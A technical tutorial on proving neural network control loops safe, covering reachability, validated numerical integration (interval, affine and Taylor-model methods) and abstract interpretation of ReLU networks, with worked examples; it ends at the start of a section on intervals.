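# Proving a neural controller safe with validated simulation and abstract interpretation

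## The control loop, the safety claim and the idea of an enclosure

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads a physical system's state at regular intervals and returns a command, such as a turn rate for an aircraft or an acceleration for a car. Engineers use such controllers where a control law is hard to design by hand or too large to store, but nobody can tell from the network's weights how the whole system will behave. Reachability analysis addresses this problem by computing a set that contains every state the system could enter within a stated time, then checking whether that set includes any dangerous states.

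When the controller is a neural network, the calculation has two parts. Validated simulation, a kind of numerical integration that returns guaranteed bounds, covers the physical motion between two decisions. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on descriptions of sets, covers the decisions the network could make. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) combines the two into one procedure and proves it sound. Several research groups now maintain tools for the same task and compare them every year; *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round.

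### The loop and its timing

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state at time t is a vector of real numbers s(t), for instance positions, angles and speeds, and an ordinary differential equation describes its motion:

s'(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t))

Here u(t) is the command. The controller reads the state only at times 0, T, 2T and so on, where T is the control period, and holds each command constant until the next one. Engineers call this a zero-order hold. The controller works this way because a computer cannot evaluate the network at every instant, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes.

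For a proof, the equation must determine the motion completely, so Clavière and colleagues require f to be continuous in t and u and Lipschitz continuous in s. Lipschitz continuity means that a change in the state changes the rate of motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives exactly one solution on each control period, and joining these solutions end to end gives one trajectory for each starting state. The trajectory is continuous, with a kink wherever the command changes. Real plants respond less abruptly, but this idealisation is common.

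Published models differ on when a command takes effect. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, assume that the computation takes no time, so the command derived from s(jT) acts from jT to (j + 1)T. They describe this assumption as common. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, do the same for their robot controllers. Clavière and colleagues let the computation last up to a full period. Their controller reads s(jT) and finishes computing by (j + 1)T, and its command acts from (j + 1)T to (j + 2)T. The plant keeps moving under the previous command during the computation, so the state of the whole loop is the pair (s, u), where u is the command in force, and the starting conditions must include an initial command.

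In a further variant, the network acts at every instant instead of at sampling times. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 comparison, currently supports only this continuous feedback and treats each benchmark as if it worked this way. These variants are different systems, so a proof about one does not carry over to another.

Besides the network, the controller usually has a pre-processing step and a post-processing step. Pre-processing turns the state into the network's input, for example by computing a distance from two positions. Post-processing turns the network's output into a command, for example by choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Most of the work discussed here uses a ReLU network. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using fixed weights, adds a fixed bias, and applies the rectified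 linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer does the same without the ReLU.

Clavière and colleagues give an example small enough to evaluate by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. For the input (1, 2):

- first hidden neuron: ReLU(−1·1 + 4·2 + 5) = ReLU(12) = 12
- second hidden neuron: ReLU(3·1 − 8·2 + 6) = ReLU(−7) = 0
- output: −0.5·12 + 1·0 + 2 = −4

For all inputs (a, b) close to (1, 2), the first neuron stays positive and the second stays at zero, so the network equals the linear function 0.5a − 2b − 0.5. Further away, a neuron switches on or off and the network equals a different linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and the number of pieces makes it hard to analyse.

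### The safety claim

A safety claim needs a set I of allowed starts, a set E of unsafe states and a time horizon τ. Write R(t) for the reachable set at time t, that is, all states the loop can be in at that time from some start in I, and R[0, τ] for the union of these sets over all instants from 0 to τ. The claim is

R[0, τ] ∩ E = ∅

One of the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe is an adaptive cruise controller, with one car following another. In the set I, the lead car has a position between 90 and 110 and a speed between 32 and 32.2, the following car has a position between 10 and 11 and a speed between 30 and 30.2, and neither car is accelerating. The lead car then brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2. A state is unsafe when the gap between the cars is smaller than 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The horizon is 5 seconds, or 50 decisions at a control period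 of 0.1 seconds.

The safety claim must cover all instants because a trajectory can enter E and leave it again between two readings of the state. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision avoidance system as not totally sound because it covered only a discrete set of instants.

No number of test runs establishes the claim. The set I contains infinitely many starts, and a run covers one of them. One might hope that neighbouring starts lead to similar runs, but a network's good behaviour at the tested points gives no such assurance. Three hidden neurons are enough to build a spike. The function

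ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − ε) + ReLU(x − a − 2ε)

is zero everywhere outside the interval from a to a + 2ε and rises to ε in the middle, and a large output weight lifts the peak to any height. A network with such a spike between two test points passes every test and still issues a wild command when the state lands in the gap. Tests could prove the claim only together with a bound on how much the behaviour can change from one start to the next, and an argument that uses such a bound is already an argument about sets.

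Test runs are good for finding violations, but an ordinary simulation has numerical error, so it cannot prove that a violation is real. The developers of CORA, another tool in the comparison, first simulate random runs. If one violates the specification, they repeat it with guaranteed bounds before accepting the violation.

### Item-level specification and trained networks

Aviation engineers have an established way to avoid reasoning about a whole system at once. Under the development standard ED-79A/ARP4754A, they start with system requirements, such as a probability of catastrophic failure below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. They refine these until each separate piece of hardware or software, called an item, has a correct and complete specification. Under the software standard ED-12C/DO-178C, they then show that each software item behaves exactly as specified.

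Clavière and colleagues argue that a trained network breaks this chain in two places. First, in most cases nobody can write the specification. The designers have only a set of example inputs with desired outputs, which doesn't define the network's behaviour for other inputs. Second, even with a full specification, training does not guarantee a network that meets it, so a check that the network behaves exactly as expected may fail "precisely because it does not". Their case study mainly illustrates the second break, since its networks only approximate the large lookup tables they imitate, and those tables could serve as a specification of sorts. They propose proving the requirement on the loop as a whole instead of at the item level, because for the whole loop it is easy to state that the aircraft must not collide.

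Certification specialists report the same problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage, the usual measure of test thoroughness, loses its meaning for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and a single test case can reach 100% because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the problem as one of traceability, because engineers cannot directly trace the low-level design that training produces back to functional needs.

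These bodies are drafting a different remedy from Clavière's. Their planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, still works down from system to item but adds a layer for the machine-learning part, with its own requirements, data management and verification. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the first release covers only assurance levels C and D, and that the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B, the most critical levels.

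Formal proof has a role on that route too. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They found the methods usable for assessing stability, robustness and intended behaviour. These are properties of a network by itself. A controller can react smoothly to every small change of input and still steer an aircraft into another one, so whichever route certification takes, a safety claim about the control loop needs a proof that covers the whole loop.

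### Enclosures and the three verdicts

In general, it is impossible to settle the claim directly by computing R[0, τ] exactly and checking whether it meets E. Clavière and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable for plants with nonlinear dynamics, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Schilling and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a 2008 result by Hainry on dynamical systems.

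If the loop can run forever, the network alone can make reachability undecidable. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) take a plant that merely adopts the command as its new state. They construct a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that performs one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer. The loop reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. For this plant, reachability becomes decidable if the number of periods is fixed, because a ReLU network turns a region with flat faces into finitely many such regions, which a computer can list. A finite horizon does not make reachability decidable for every system, however. In *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) recall that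 bounded reachability is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid automata, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

Checking a property of a single pass through the network is decidable but can take a lot of computation. Suppose linear constraints describe a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and the question is whether some input from the first set produces an output in the second. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is hard because each hidden neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own linear function. Solver-based methods can give exact answers for a network in isolation, but Clavière and colleagues note that they often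 need too much computation for networks of realistic size.

An algorithm can still give an answer that errs on one side only. The procedure of Gao and colleagues returns either "safe", which is always correct, or "δ-unsafe", which means that the system would violate the requirement under some perturbation of its description no larger than δ. For a wide range of nonlinear systems, an algorithm can always return one of these two answers. Enclosures also err on one side only, but without a guarantee that the error stays below a chosen δ.

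An enclosure is a computed set C that is guaranteed to contain the true set, which here means R[0, τ] ⊆ C. If C and E have no state in common, then neither do R[0, τ] and E, and the verdict is safe. If C and E overlap, the verdict is unknown, because the states they share may be reachable or may belong to the surplus that the computation added.

A verdict of "unsafe" requires an allowed starting state from which the trajectory enters E. Enclosing the trajectory from that single state can prove this, because if the whole enclosure lies inside E at some instant, so does the true state. JuliaReach, a third tool in the comparison, searches for violations this way. Schilling and colleagues use the same inclusion to prove that trajectories reach a target set. If the enclosure for some time interval lies entirely within the set, every trajectory reaches it.

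A method is sound if it never declares a system safe when the system, as modelled, is unsafe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because the set of all conceivable states is a valid enclosure of anything, but that enclosure always yields "unknown". The difficult part is precision, which means finding enclosures that contain little beyond what they must enclose.

### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

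The simplest enclosures are intervals, or boxes when there are several variables. Interval arithmetic extends the ordinary operations to them:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

A program that evaluates an expression with these rules gets an interval that contains every value the expression can take. It rounds each lower end down and each upper end up so that rounding errors cannot exclude any of those values.

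The computed interval is guaranteed to contain the true range, but it can be wider. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule treats the two operands as independent, so it allows for the case where the first x is 0 and the second is 1. This is called the dependency problem, and because of it, equivalent expressions can give different intervals. On [0, 1], x·(1 − x) evaluates to [0, 1], while the equivalent 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² evaluates to the exact range, [0, 1/4], because x occurs only once, provided the program squares the bracket as one operation. Smaller intervals also help, since on an interval of width w the expression x − x evaluates to [−w, w].

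### A one-dimensional example

A loop with a single state variable is enough to watch this happen in a controller. The plant is x' = u, the control period is T = 0.5, and the command takes effect at once. The network has two hidden neurons:

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 0.8 the hidden neurons output 0.8 and 0, and the network outputs −0.8. For x = −0.6 they output 0 and 0.6, and the network outputs 0.6. N(x) = −x for every x, so the controller pushes the state back towards zero. The initial states are all the points in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2.

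This loop can be solved exactly. From a state x at the start of a period, the plant moves at the constant rate −x, so it reaches (1 − t)·x after time t and 0.5·x at the end of the period. The true set of states therefore halves each period, from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.25, 0.25]. The distance from zero never grows between readings, so the loop never leaves [−1, 1] and is safe for any horizon.

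The timing convention changes these numbers. From x = 1, the state after one period is 0.5 if the command acts at once and about 0.61 if the network acts continuously. If the command arrives one period late and the initial command is 0, the state is still 1 after one period and later swings past zero to −0.25. With a longer period, the timing convention can also change the safety verdict. At T = 1.5, immediate commands take the state from 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25, which is safe, but delayed commands make the state swing more and more widely until it passes 2 during the sixth period.

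With T = 0.5 and immediate commands, the state at the end of a period is x + 0.5·N(x) = x − 0.5·x. The variable occurs twice, as in x − x, once from the plant and once from the network. An analysis that bounds the plant and the network separately and passes only intervals between them loses the fact that both occurrences are the same number.

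## Enclosing the plant's motion between two controller decisions

In the one-dimensional example, the plant moved at a constant rate between readings, so a formula gave its position at every instant. Most plants have no such formula, so validated simulation has to compute bounds that contain every trajectory starting in a given box, allowing for the error of the numerical method.

The command u is constant within one control period, so if it is known only as an interval, the analyst can add it to the state as a variable with u' = 0. If f depends on time, the analyst can add t in the same way, with t' = 1 (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016, *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods*). The problem then has the form s' = f(s), with a box [s0] of starting states.

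Validated solvers cut time into steps of length h and process each step in two stages. The first stage finds a rough box that contains the whole motion during the step, and the second uses that box to compute a much tighter one for the end of the step. This is usually called the Lohner method, after Rudolf Lohner, whose program AWA made it widely known in the 1980s. Fazal and Neumaier, in *Error bounds for initial value problems by optimization*, trace the scheme further back to Ramon Moore's first enclosure method. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem with a Complete Validated Algorithm*, write that all validated algorithms appear to follow this two-stage scheme.

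### Stage one: a rough box for the whole step

The solver guesses a box B and checks one inclusion:

[s0] + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B

Here f(B) is the interval evaluation of f over B, so it contains every velocity the plant can have while its state is in B. The left-hand side contains every point the plant can reach from [s0] at these velocities within time h. If all these points lie in B, no trajectory that starts in [s0] leaves B during the step.

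This looks circular, because the velocities come from B and the conclusion is that the state stays in B. A fixed-point theorem turns it into a proof. In integral form, the differential equation reads

s(t) = s0 + ∫₀ᵗ f(s(r)) dr

The right-hand side defines the Picard operator, which maps one function of time to another. A solution is a function that the operator leaves unchanged. For any continuous function on [0, h] with values in B, the integrand stays in f(B), so the operator's result stays in [s0] + [0, h] · f(B), and therefore in B by the inclusion. The operator thus maps the set of all such functions into itself. If it also shrinks the distance between any two of them by at least a fixed factor, then by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point in the set. That fixed point is the solution, and its values lie in B.

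Zhang and Yap give the textbook version of the shrinking condition, h < 1/L, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f. A solver doesn't have to test this separately from the inclusion. If the distance between two functions weights their difference at time t by e^(−2Lt), the operator at least halves that distance for any h. So checking the inclusion is enough, provided f is Lipschitz continuous on B.

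For x' = −x with starting values [1, 1.1] and h = 0.1, the solver might guess B = [0.85, 1.1]. The velocities over B are [−1.1, −0.85], and multiplying by [0, 0.1] gives [−0.11, 0]. Adding the starting interval makes the left-hand side [0.89, 1.1]. This lies inside B, so the check succeeds, and the solver can replace B with this smaller valid enclosure. A second pass changes nothing in this example. The true range over the whole step is about [0.9048, 1.1].

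Any method can produce the guess, since only the check has to be rigorous. DynIBEX, the library that Clavière and colleagues use for their plant, takes one unvalidated integration step, draws a box around the start and the approximate end, and inflates it by 10%. If the inclusion fails, the library uses the left-hand side as its next guess. If it still fails after a set number of attempts, which depends on the number of variables, the library halves h and starts the step again.

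The check can fail even when a solution exists. For x' = x² with x(0) = 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. A box with upper end b passes only if 1 + h·b² ≤ b, and no b satisfies this once h exceeds 1/4. A step of 0.3 therefore fails, although the solution exists until t = 1. Every later step can cover at most a quarter of the remaining time, so the steps keep shrinking and never reach t = 1. The Lipschitz condition that Clavière and colleagues impose on the plant excludes such equations, but a model may meet that condition only in part of the state space. In that case, stage one proves that the solution exists as well as bounding it.

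Small steps require more computation, and Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce (2001), in *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness*, describe taking large steps as a major difficulty of this stage. They propose replacing the crude product [0, h] · f(B) with a higher-order enclosure. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot show how to build one from Runge–Kutta formulas, but use a third-order Taylor version in their own tests.

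### Stage two: a tight box for the end of the step

The rough box is a poor starting point for the next step. If a solver carried only rough boxes forward in the example, the box after nine steps would be [0.01, 1.1], while the true set is about [0.41, 0.45].

Stage two applies an integration formula and adds a bound on its error. The simplest formula is Euler's, s0 + h·f(s0), which follows the tangent for the length of the step. Taylor's theorem gives the exact difference between the tangent and the solution:

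s(h) = s0 + h·f(s0) + (h²/2)·s''(ξ)

for some instant ξ within the step. (With several variables, each has its own ξ.) The last term is the local truncation error. Nobody knows ξ, but the state at that instant lies in B, so evaluating s'' over the whole of B gives an interval that must contain the error. This is why the rough box has to come first.

For x' = −x the second derivative is x itself, so the error lies in 0.005 · [0.89, 1.1] = [0.00445, 0.0055]. The Euler part can be written in two ways, and they give different answers:

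| How the program evaluates the Euler part | Euler part | End of step, with the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − h)·x | [0.9, 0.99] | [0.90445, 0.9955] |
| x − h·x | [0.89, 1.0] | [0.89445, 1.0055] |
| true set | | about [0.9048, 0.9953] |

The second row shows the dependency problem again. Its box grows from width 0.1 to 0.111, although the plant's trajectories converge. Ten such steps multiply the box's width by at least 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6, while the true set of states shrinks to e⁻¹, about 0.37, of its original width.

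A higher-order formula uses more terms of the Taylor series, which reduces the truncation error. With terms up to h³, the width of the error bound in the example falls from about 0.001 to less than 0.000001, and the factored form gives the true set to within a millionth. But the same formula evaluated term by term returns [0.8948, 1.0054], which is hardly better than Euler's result, because a higher order does not reduce the overestimation caused by dependency.

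Most formulas can't be factored by hand like this one. A general remedy is the mean value form, which evaluates the formula at the centre of the box and adds its derivative, bounded over the box, times the distance from the centre. Here that gives 0.945 + 0.9 · [−0.05, 0.05] = [0.9, 0.99], however the expression is written.

Higher-order formulas need higher derivatives of f. These do not exist where the plant model has a kink, such as where an actuator saturates or a friction term changes sign, so the analyst must split the motion there or use a lower-order formula. For the same reason, no step may extend across a change of command.

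### Why a safety proof needs both boxes

The next step starts from the tight box, which at the end of a control period contains the states that the controller may read. The rough box covers the motion during the step. In the aircraft case study of Clavière and colleagues, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the unsafe set E is a circle of radius 500 feet around one of them. In a head-on encounter, the other aircraft can cross the whole circle in 1000/1300 seconds, or about 0.77 seconds, which is less than the one-second control period. The verifier must therefore compare the rough boxes with E, and a loose rough box can lead to the verdict "unknown" even when the tight boxes are very precise.

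### The wrapping effect

With more than one variable a further source of growth appears, which has nothing to do with truncation error. Consider the plant

x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = x₁

Its exact solution turns every state around the origin by an angle h in a step of length h. A square of width w keeps its size and shape but ends the step tilted, and the smallest upright box around it has width w·(cos h + sin h). The next step turns that whole larger box and encloses it again, and this repeated growth is called the wrapping effect.

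Taking smaller steps, the usual response to numerical error, makes wrapping worse. Over a full turn in n steps, the width grows by a factor of (cos h + sin h)ⁿ, where h = 2π/n. This factor is 16 for eight steps, about 366 for a hundred and about 515 for a thousand, and it tends to e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink.

An eigenvalue calculation gives the same number. If A is the matrix that carries the state through one step, the widths of the upright boxes are multiplied at each step by |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries. For the rotation, the eigenvalues of A have size 1, but the largest eigenvalue of |A| is cos h + sin h. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson similarly link wrapping to the numerical stability of the interval method, so reducing it means finding a more stable way to advance the solution.

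Rotation is common in controlled systems. If an analyst describes another aircraft's position in axes that turn with the controlled aircraft, the position box rotates whenever the controlled aircraft turns. A turn of 3 degrees per second for 20 seconds rotates the box by 60 degrees, and the limiting growth factor is e^(π/3), or about 2.8. That is tolerable if the initial box is small, but the growth is much larger for an oscillating plant that completes several cycles within the horizon.

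### Rotated coordinates

Lohner's remedy is to let the coordinate axes turn with the set. His method also keeps the initial width apart from the errors that accumulate step by step, a separation that *Algorithm for rigorous integration of Delay Differential Equations* (2016) describes as his original idea. The solver stores the set as

m + C·r₀ + Q·r

where m is a centre point, r₀ the initial box shifted to the origin, C a matrix that records how the motion has deformed it, and r a box of accumulated errors in the coordinates given by Q. Suppose the next step multiplies deviations by A and adds a new error e. The centre moves by the integration formula, and C becomes A·C with no re-enclosing. For the errors, the solver factorises A·Q into Q'·R, where Q' is orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. The new error box is

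r' = R·r + Q'ᵀ·e

For the rotating plant, R can be the identity, so old errors keep their size and new ones add to them. In a nonlinear plant, A varies over the set, and e includes the part of that variation that the stored matrices don't capture.

Using A·Q itself as the new coordinate system would fit the set more closely, but in many systems one direction stretches faster than the others, so the columns of the product become almost parallel and its inverse becomes enormous. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because its inverse is its transpose, which *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) gives as the reason for the choice. Fazal and Neumaier credit the QR factorisation in AWA with making Moore's method numerically more stable. Zhang and Yap report that specialists regard this factorisation as the best technique against wrapping, but add that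 nobody has studied the complexity and numerical issues of repeating such transformations many times, and that these issues look formidable.

Zhang and Yap instead use the logarithmic norm, which gives a number μ such that the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of e^(μt) in time t. This number can be negative. For x' = −x, μ is −1, which is the true rate of contraction. For the rotating plant, μ is 0, so a disc stays a disc of the same size.

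### Affine forms and zonotopes

An affine form represents an uncertain quantity as

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ

where each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Two quantities that share a symbol depend on each other, and the arithmetic preserves this. The starting interval [1, 1.1] becomes 1.05 + 0.05ε₁. Subtracting a tenth of it leaves 0.945 + 0.045ε₁, which is [0.9, 0.99], without any rewriting of x − h·x.

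With several variables the result is a zonotope, a convex shape with central symmetry. Any linear map, including a rotation, turns a zonotope into another zonotope, so the rotating plant causes no wrapping. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot ran this plant for 100 seconds, about 16 turns, with the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula and a starting box of width 0.1. The boxes kept a stable size throughout. Upright boxes re-enclosed at small steps would have grown by a factor of nearly e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³.

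Affine arithmetic is less accurate for products. Multiplying two affine forms creates terms such as ε₁ε₂, which an affine form cannot represent, so the program replaces them all with one new symbol, scaled to cover their total size. For x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, the interval [0, 1], the product x·x becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where ε₂ is the new symbol. Its range is [−0.5, 1], whereas plain interval multiplication gives [0, 1]. Affine arithmetic therefore suits narrow sets, on which the plant is nearly linear, but can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic on wide ones.

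Every nonlinear operation adds symbols, which slow the calculation as they accumulate. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot say that this problem has no good solution. Their library periodically gathers all symbols with coefficients below a user-set threshold. Intersections are also a problem because the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Where the algorithm needs intersections, it uses intervals and evaluates the final formula again in affine arithmetic.

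### Taylor models

In *Taylor Model Based Verified Integration for the Volterra Equations*, Makino and Berz attribute most of the overestimation in interval arithmetic to missing information about how quantities depend on one another. A Taylor model keeps that information to higher order. It consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval I such that the true function lies in p + I everywhere on a stated domain. When it encloses a plant's motion, the variables of p are the starting values and the time.

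The fixed-point check carries over, with functions in place of boxes. For x' = −x, try

p = x₀·(1 − t + t²/2), I = [−0.0002, 0.00003]

for x₀ in [1, 1.1] and t in [0, 0.1]. Applying the Picard operator to p + I gives back p, plus −x₀t³/6, plus −t·I. Over the domain, the cubic term lies in [−0.00018334, 0] and the last term in [−0.000003, 0.00002]. Their sum lies inside I, so p + I encloses every solution. Setting t = 0.1 gives [0.9048, 0.99553] for the end of the step, and letting t vary covers the instants before it. One object thus supplies both of the enclosures that a safety proof needs.

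A Taylor model's polynomial can curve, so it can closely follow a set that a nonlinear plant has bent into a banana shape, which no box or zonotope can do. Wrapping then affects only the small remainder. However, the polynomials grow quickly with the number of variables. A full polynomial of degree 4 has 126 coefficients in 5 variables and 1,820 in 12, and each state variable needs its own polynomial. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, find that such enclosures can handle larger initial sets, stronger nonlinearity and longer horizons, but often require heavy computation. Their tool propagates the polynomials through the network, so they also describe the controller's command.

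Raising the degree of a Taylor expansion does not always tighten the enclosure. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) illustrates this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. The series around 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2, so on the full interval a higher degree makes the enclosure worse. At degree 10 it is 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, comes within a factor of 1.3. The problem affects plants with rational terms, such as gravity or some forms of damping. For polynomial equations, the two methods return identical sets. The paper's proofs cover only a discretised plant. To account for the discretisation error and the motion between instants, Xie and Alanwar point to validated Runge–Kutta integrators. Until tools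 adopt another basis, an analyst whose plant has rational terms can divide the initial set into parts narrow enough for the Taylor series.

### Validated Runge–Kutta methods and DynIBEX

Runge–Kutta formulas advance the state by evaluating f at several intermediate points and averaging the results, without computing derivatives of f. Ordinary simulation relies on them heavily, but validated simulation long relied mostly on Taylor series, because their remainder is easy to write down and the error of a Runge–Kutta formula is complicated. One group worked out this error by hand for particular formulas and asserted that no general expression for arbitrary order was possible.

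Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot obtain one from John Butcher's theory of these methods. Both the exact solution and the numerical result have a Taylor series in h, and Butcher expressed the two series in the same building blocks, products of derivatives of f that correspond to rooted trees. A formula of order p matches the exact solution in all terms up to hᵖ. The truncation error is therefore the difference between the next terms:

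(hᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1)!) · Σ α(τ)·[1 − γ(τ)·φ(τ)]·F(τ)(s(ξ))

The sum runs over all trees τ with p + 1 nodes. F(τ) is the product of derivatives for τ, α and γ are whole numbers that depend only on the tree's shape, and φ depends on the coefficients of the chosen formula. As before, the program evaluates F(τ) over B because ξ is unknown. For Euler's method there is a single tree, φ is 0, and the expression reduces to (h²/2)·f'f, the term used for x' = −x above.

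A program can prepare everything except F(τ) in advance. Evaluating F(τ) is slow because the work for an M-th derivative in n variables grows like nᴹ⁺¹. A fourth-order formula needs derivatives up to the fourth, so nᴹ⁺¹ reaches about 3,000 for 5 variables and 250,000 for 12. The developers conclude that the method is efficient only for problems of small dimension.

Validated Runge–Kutta methods let the user choose among formulas with different stability properties. In implicit formulas, the intermediate values depend on each other, so the program must solve for them. These formulas suit stiff equations, where some components decay much faster than others and explicit formulas need tiny steps. On the VERICOMP collection of test problems, the validated Runge–Kutta methods produced the tightest enclosure after one second in 103 cases, and the established Taylor-series solver VNODE-LP did so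 in 70. Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot concede that the number of competing variants biases these counts, so the counts show little more than that the approach is competitive.

DynIBEX implements these methods as an extension of Ibex, a C++ library for constraints over real numbers. According to the project's page, version 2.3 dates from February 2025. The library uses affine forms instead of QR factorisation, so an uncertain parameter need not become an extra state variable. In one example on the page, the uncertain parameter is a car's mass, which lies between 990 and 1010. The library can compute the truncation error by symbolic or automatic differentiation.

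### Choosing the step, the order and the number of sub-steps

The order and the step size trade off against each other. *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) gives the largest step that keeps the error below a tolerance δ at order m as

h = (δ / c)^(1/(m+1))

where c is the size of the Taylor coefficient of order m + 1. For x' = −x near 1 and a tolerance of one millionth, Euler's method permits steps of about 0.0013 and a fourth-order method steps of about 0.16. The fourth-order step costs more, but there are 120 times fewer of them. Beyond some order the gain stops, because stage one limits h as well. With the simple check, x' = −x never allows a step of 1 or more.

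DynIBEX adjusts h after each step by comparing the truncation error with a user-set tolerance. If the error is too large, DynIBEX halves h and repeats the step. Otherwise it accepts the step and makes the next one between 0.4 and 1.8 times as long. The tolerance affects only precision and running time, because the enclosure always includes the computed error.

A closed-loop analysis has one more setting, the number M of sub-steps per control period. Clavière and colleagues divide each period into M equal parts, run both stages on every part and keep all M rough boxes. They use M = 10 with a period of one second. Several small boxes can enclose the motion more tightly than one large box. If a unit square moves 10 units to the right and 10 units up during a period, one rough box around the whole motion has an area of 121. Ten boxes along the path cover an area of 31, and the square itself sweeps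 an area of 21. The single box may therefore touch the unsafe set when the ten smaller boxes miss it.

Running time and the number of boxes to compare with E both grow in proportion to M. Wrapping also limits M, though less visibly, because the published algorithm passes an axis-aligned box from one sub-step to the next. Any zonotope that the integrator builds therefore loses its orientation M times per period. For a plant that rotates, it is better to pass the zonotope and use boxes only for the comparison with E.

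### Signs of failure

Stage one may find no box B, however often the solver halves the step. The trajectories may blow up, or the starting box may be so wide that f(B) contains extreme velocities no single trajectory has. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by running the same step from one point in the box. If the step succeeds from that point, the box is too wide and the analyst should divide it. Solvers report this failure differently, and some may not report it at all. In the pseudocode that Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot published, the loop has no exit if the check still fails at the smallest permitted step. Zhang and Yap know of no earlier solver that was proven to halt. Theirs halts whenever all the solutions exist, and the user doesn't have to supply a step size or order. However, it may shrink the starting box to reach a requested precision, and a safety proof must then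 cover the removed starting points in separate runs.

Stage two can fail more gradually, with end boxes that grow much faster than the spread of ordinary simulations from the same starting points. A wide box produces a wide B, which produces a large error bound and a still wider box, so the growth accelerates until the numbers overflow or stage one can no longer find a box. Halving h helps locate the cause. At order p, this reduces the truncation error of each step by a factor of about 2ᵖ⁺¹, so if the final width shrinks sharply, the steps were too long. If the width stays the same or increases, the growth comes from dependency or wrapping, and the analyst needs another set representation or a smaller starting box.

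## Bounding the network's output over a set of inputs

Validated simulation gives a box of states that the controller might read at the end of a control period. Abstract interpretation must then bound the commands that the controller could return for those states.

### Abstract transformers

Let F be a function, such as one layer of a network. An abstract transformer for F is a procedure F# that takes a description of an input set X and returns a description of a set containing every possible output:

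F#(X) ⊇ F(X)

Clavière and colleagues define transformers on boxes, but other kinds of sets work too. The family of sets that a method can describe is its abstract domain.

A network applies its layers one after another, so a sound transformer for each layer gives a sound transformer for the network. For two layers F₁ and F₂,

F₂#(F₁#(X)) ⊇ F₂(F₁#(X)) ⊇ F₂(F₁(X))

The first inclusion holds because F₂# is sound for every set it receives. The second holds because F₁#(X) contains F₁(X), and a function's outputs over a set include its outputs over any subset. The same argument extends to any number of layers and to the steps before and after the network. Precision declines with depth because each layer processes the surplus values from all earlier layers along with the true ones.

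*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought abstract interpretation to neural networks to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to all slightly altered versions of an image. Most later methods were also developed for classifiers, but a controller needs the same kind of bound on its network's output.

### Intervals

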